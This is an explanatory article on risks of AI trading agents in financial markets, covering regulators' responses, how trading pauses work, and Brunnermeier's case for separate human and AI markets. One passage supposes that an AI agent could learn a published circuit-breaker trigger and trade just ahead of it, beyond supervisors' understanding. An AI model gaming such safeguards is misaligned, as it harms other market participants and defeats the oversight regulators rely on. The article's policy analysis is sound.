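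In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook (2026) listed more correlated trading among the possible risks of AI-driven trading. She also cited Hansen and Lee's experiment as a sign that AI agents might cause fewer bubbles, although the agents in that experiment did not share their signals.

On June 23, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers and stock markets, to ask for its views on brokers that let customers' AI agents trade (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risks to market integrity, and who is legally responsible for what agents do (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). They also asked whether Congress needs to act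 (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026). A blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), counted 13 questions with a deadline of July 31 and found no public answer by August 13.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in June on sound practices for adopting AI. There are now 12 practices, and Business Quarter reports that they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. A firm can follow all of them well and still run the same model on the same news as many other firms.

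### How trading pauses work

Breeden also asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Exchanges already pause trading in response to price moves. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

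Wang and Saxena modelled their pause on the separate rule for single shares, which stops trading for at least five minutes. The exchange then collects the waiting orders and restarts trading at a single price that matches as many of them as possible.

Trading pauses help when willing buyers exist but haven't yet entered the market. Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that people who would gladly buy in a crash may hold back because they can't tell what price their orders will get. A pause lets the exchange show supply and demand before these buyers commit. But Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that a pause can also hasten a fall, because traders who expect the pause may sell before it starts.

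Another weakness of a trading pause against correlated overconfidence is that it is triggered by how far the price has moved, not how far it is from the share's value. If a share worth $105 trades at $108, the error is under 3%, too small to look unusual. An accurate rise from $100 to $120 is more likely to trigger a pause. Agents that reread the same report during a five-minute pause will also probably return with the same orders, unless the pause gives someone time to correct the report or other traders time to take the opposite side.

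### A market kept for people

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, thinks regulators can't rely on safeguards such as circuit breakers and kill switches. His paper for the August Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), calls them "partly an illusion". His argument rests on what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which an AI agent can learn how people think and respond but may act on a decision rule that people can't put into human concepts. By contrast, when a used-car seller hides a fault, the buyer would understand it if she were told.

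If that is right, a pause could fail. An agent could learn the published trigger and trade just ahead of it, and the extra minutes would be of little use to supervisors who couldn't work out why the agents were selling. Brunnermeier therefore favours segmented markets, so that people could go on trading if the part with AI agents failed.

Splitting a market has drawbacks. In Kyle's model, if the noise traders divide evenly between two separate markets and each market has as many informed traders as before, every share bought moves the price about 41% more. People in the human market would also lose whatever the agents' trading reveals about a share's value. If some traders could use both markets, they would keep the two prices close together, but they would spread a crash from one market to the other.

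Brunnermeier presents his proposals as speculative preparation for an extreme scenario, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. His argument is strongest for programs that learn to maximise profit by methods nobody can follow. It fits the thousand-agent case less well, because the reasoning there is easy to understand. The agent bought because the report was good, but people can't see how many other agents reasoned the same way.

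Removing AI agents from a market might not restore independent judgement either. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. If investors ask the same few models about the same report and place the orders themselves, the shared opinion still enters the market, but more slowly.
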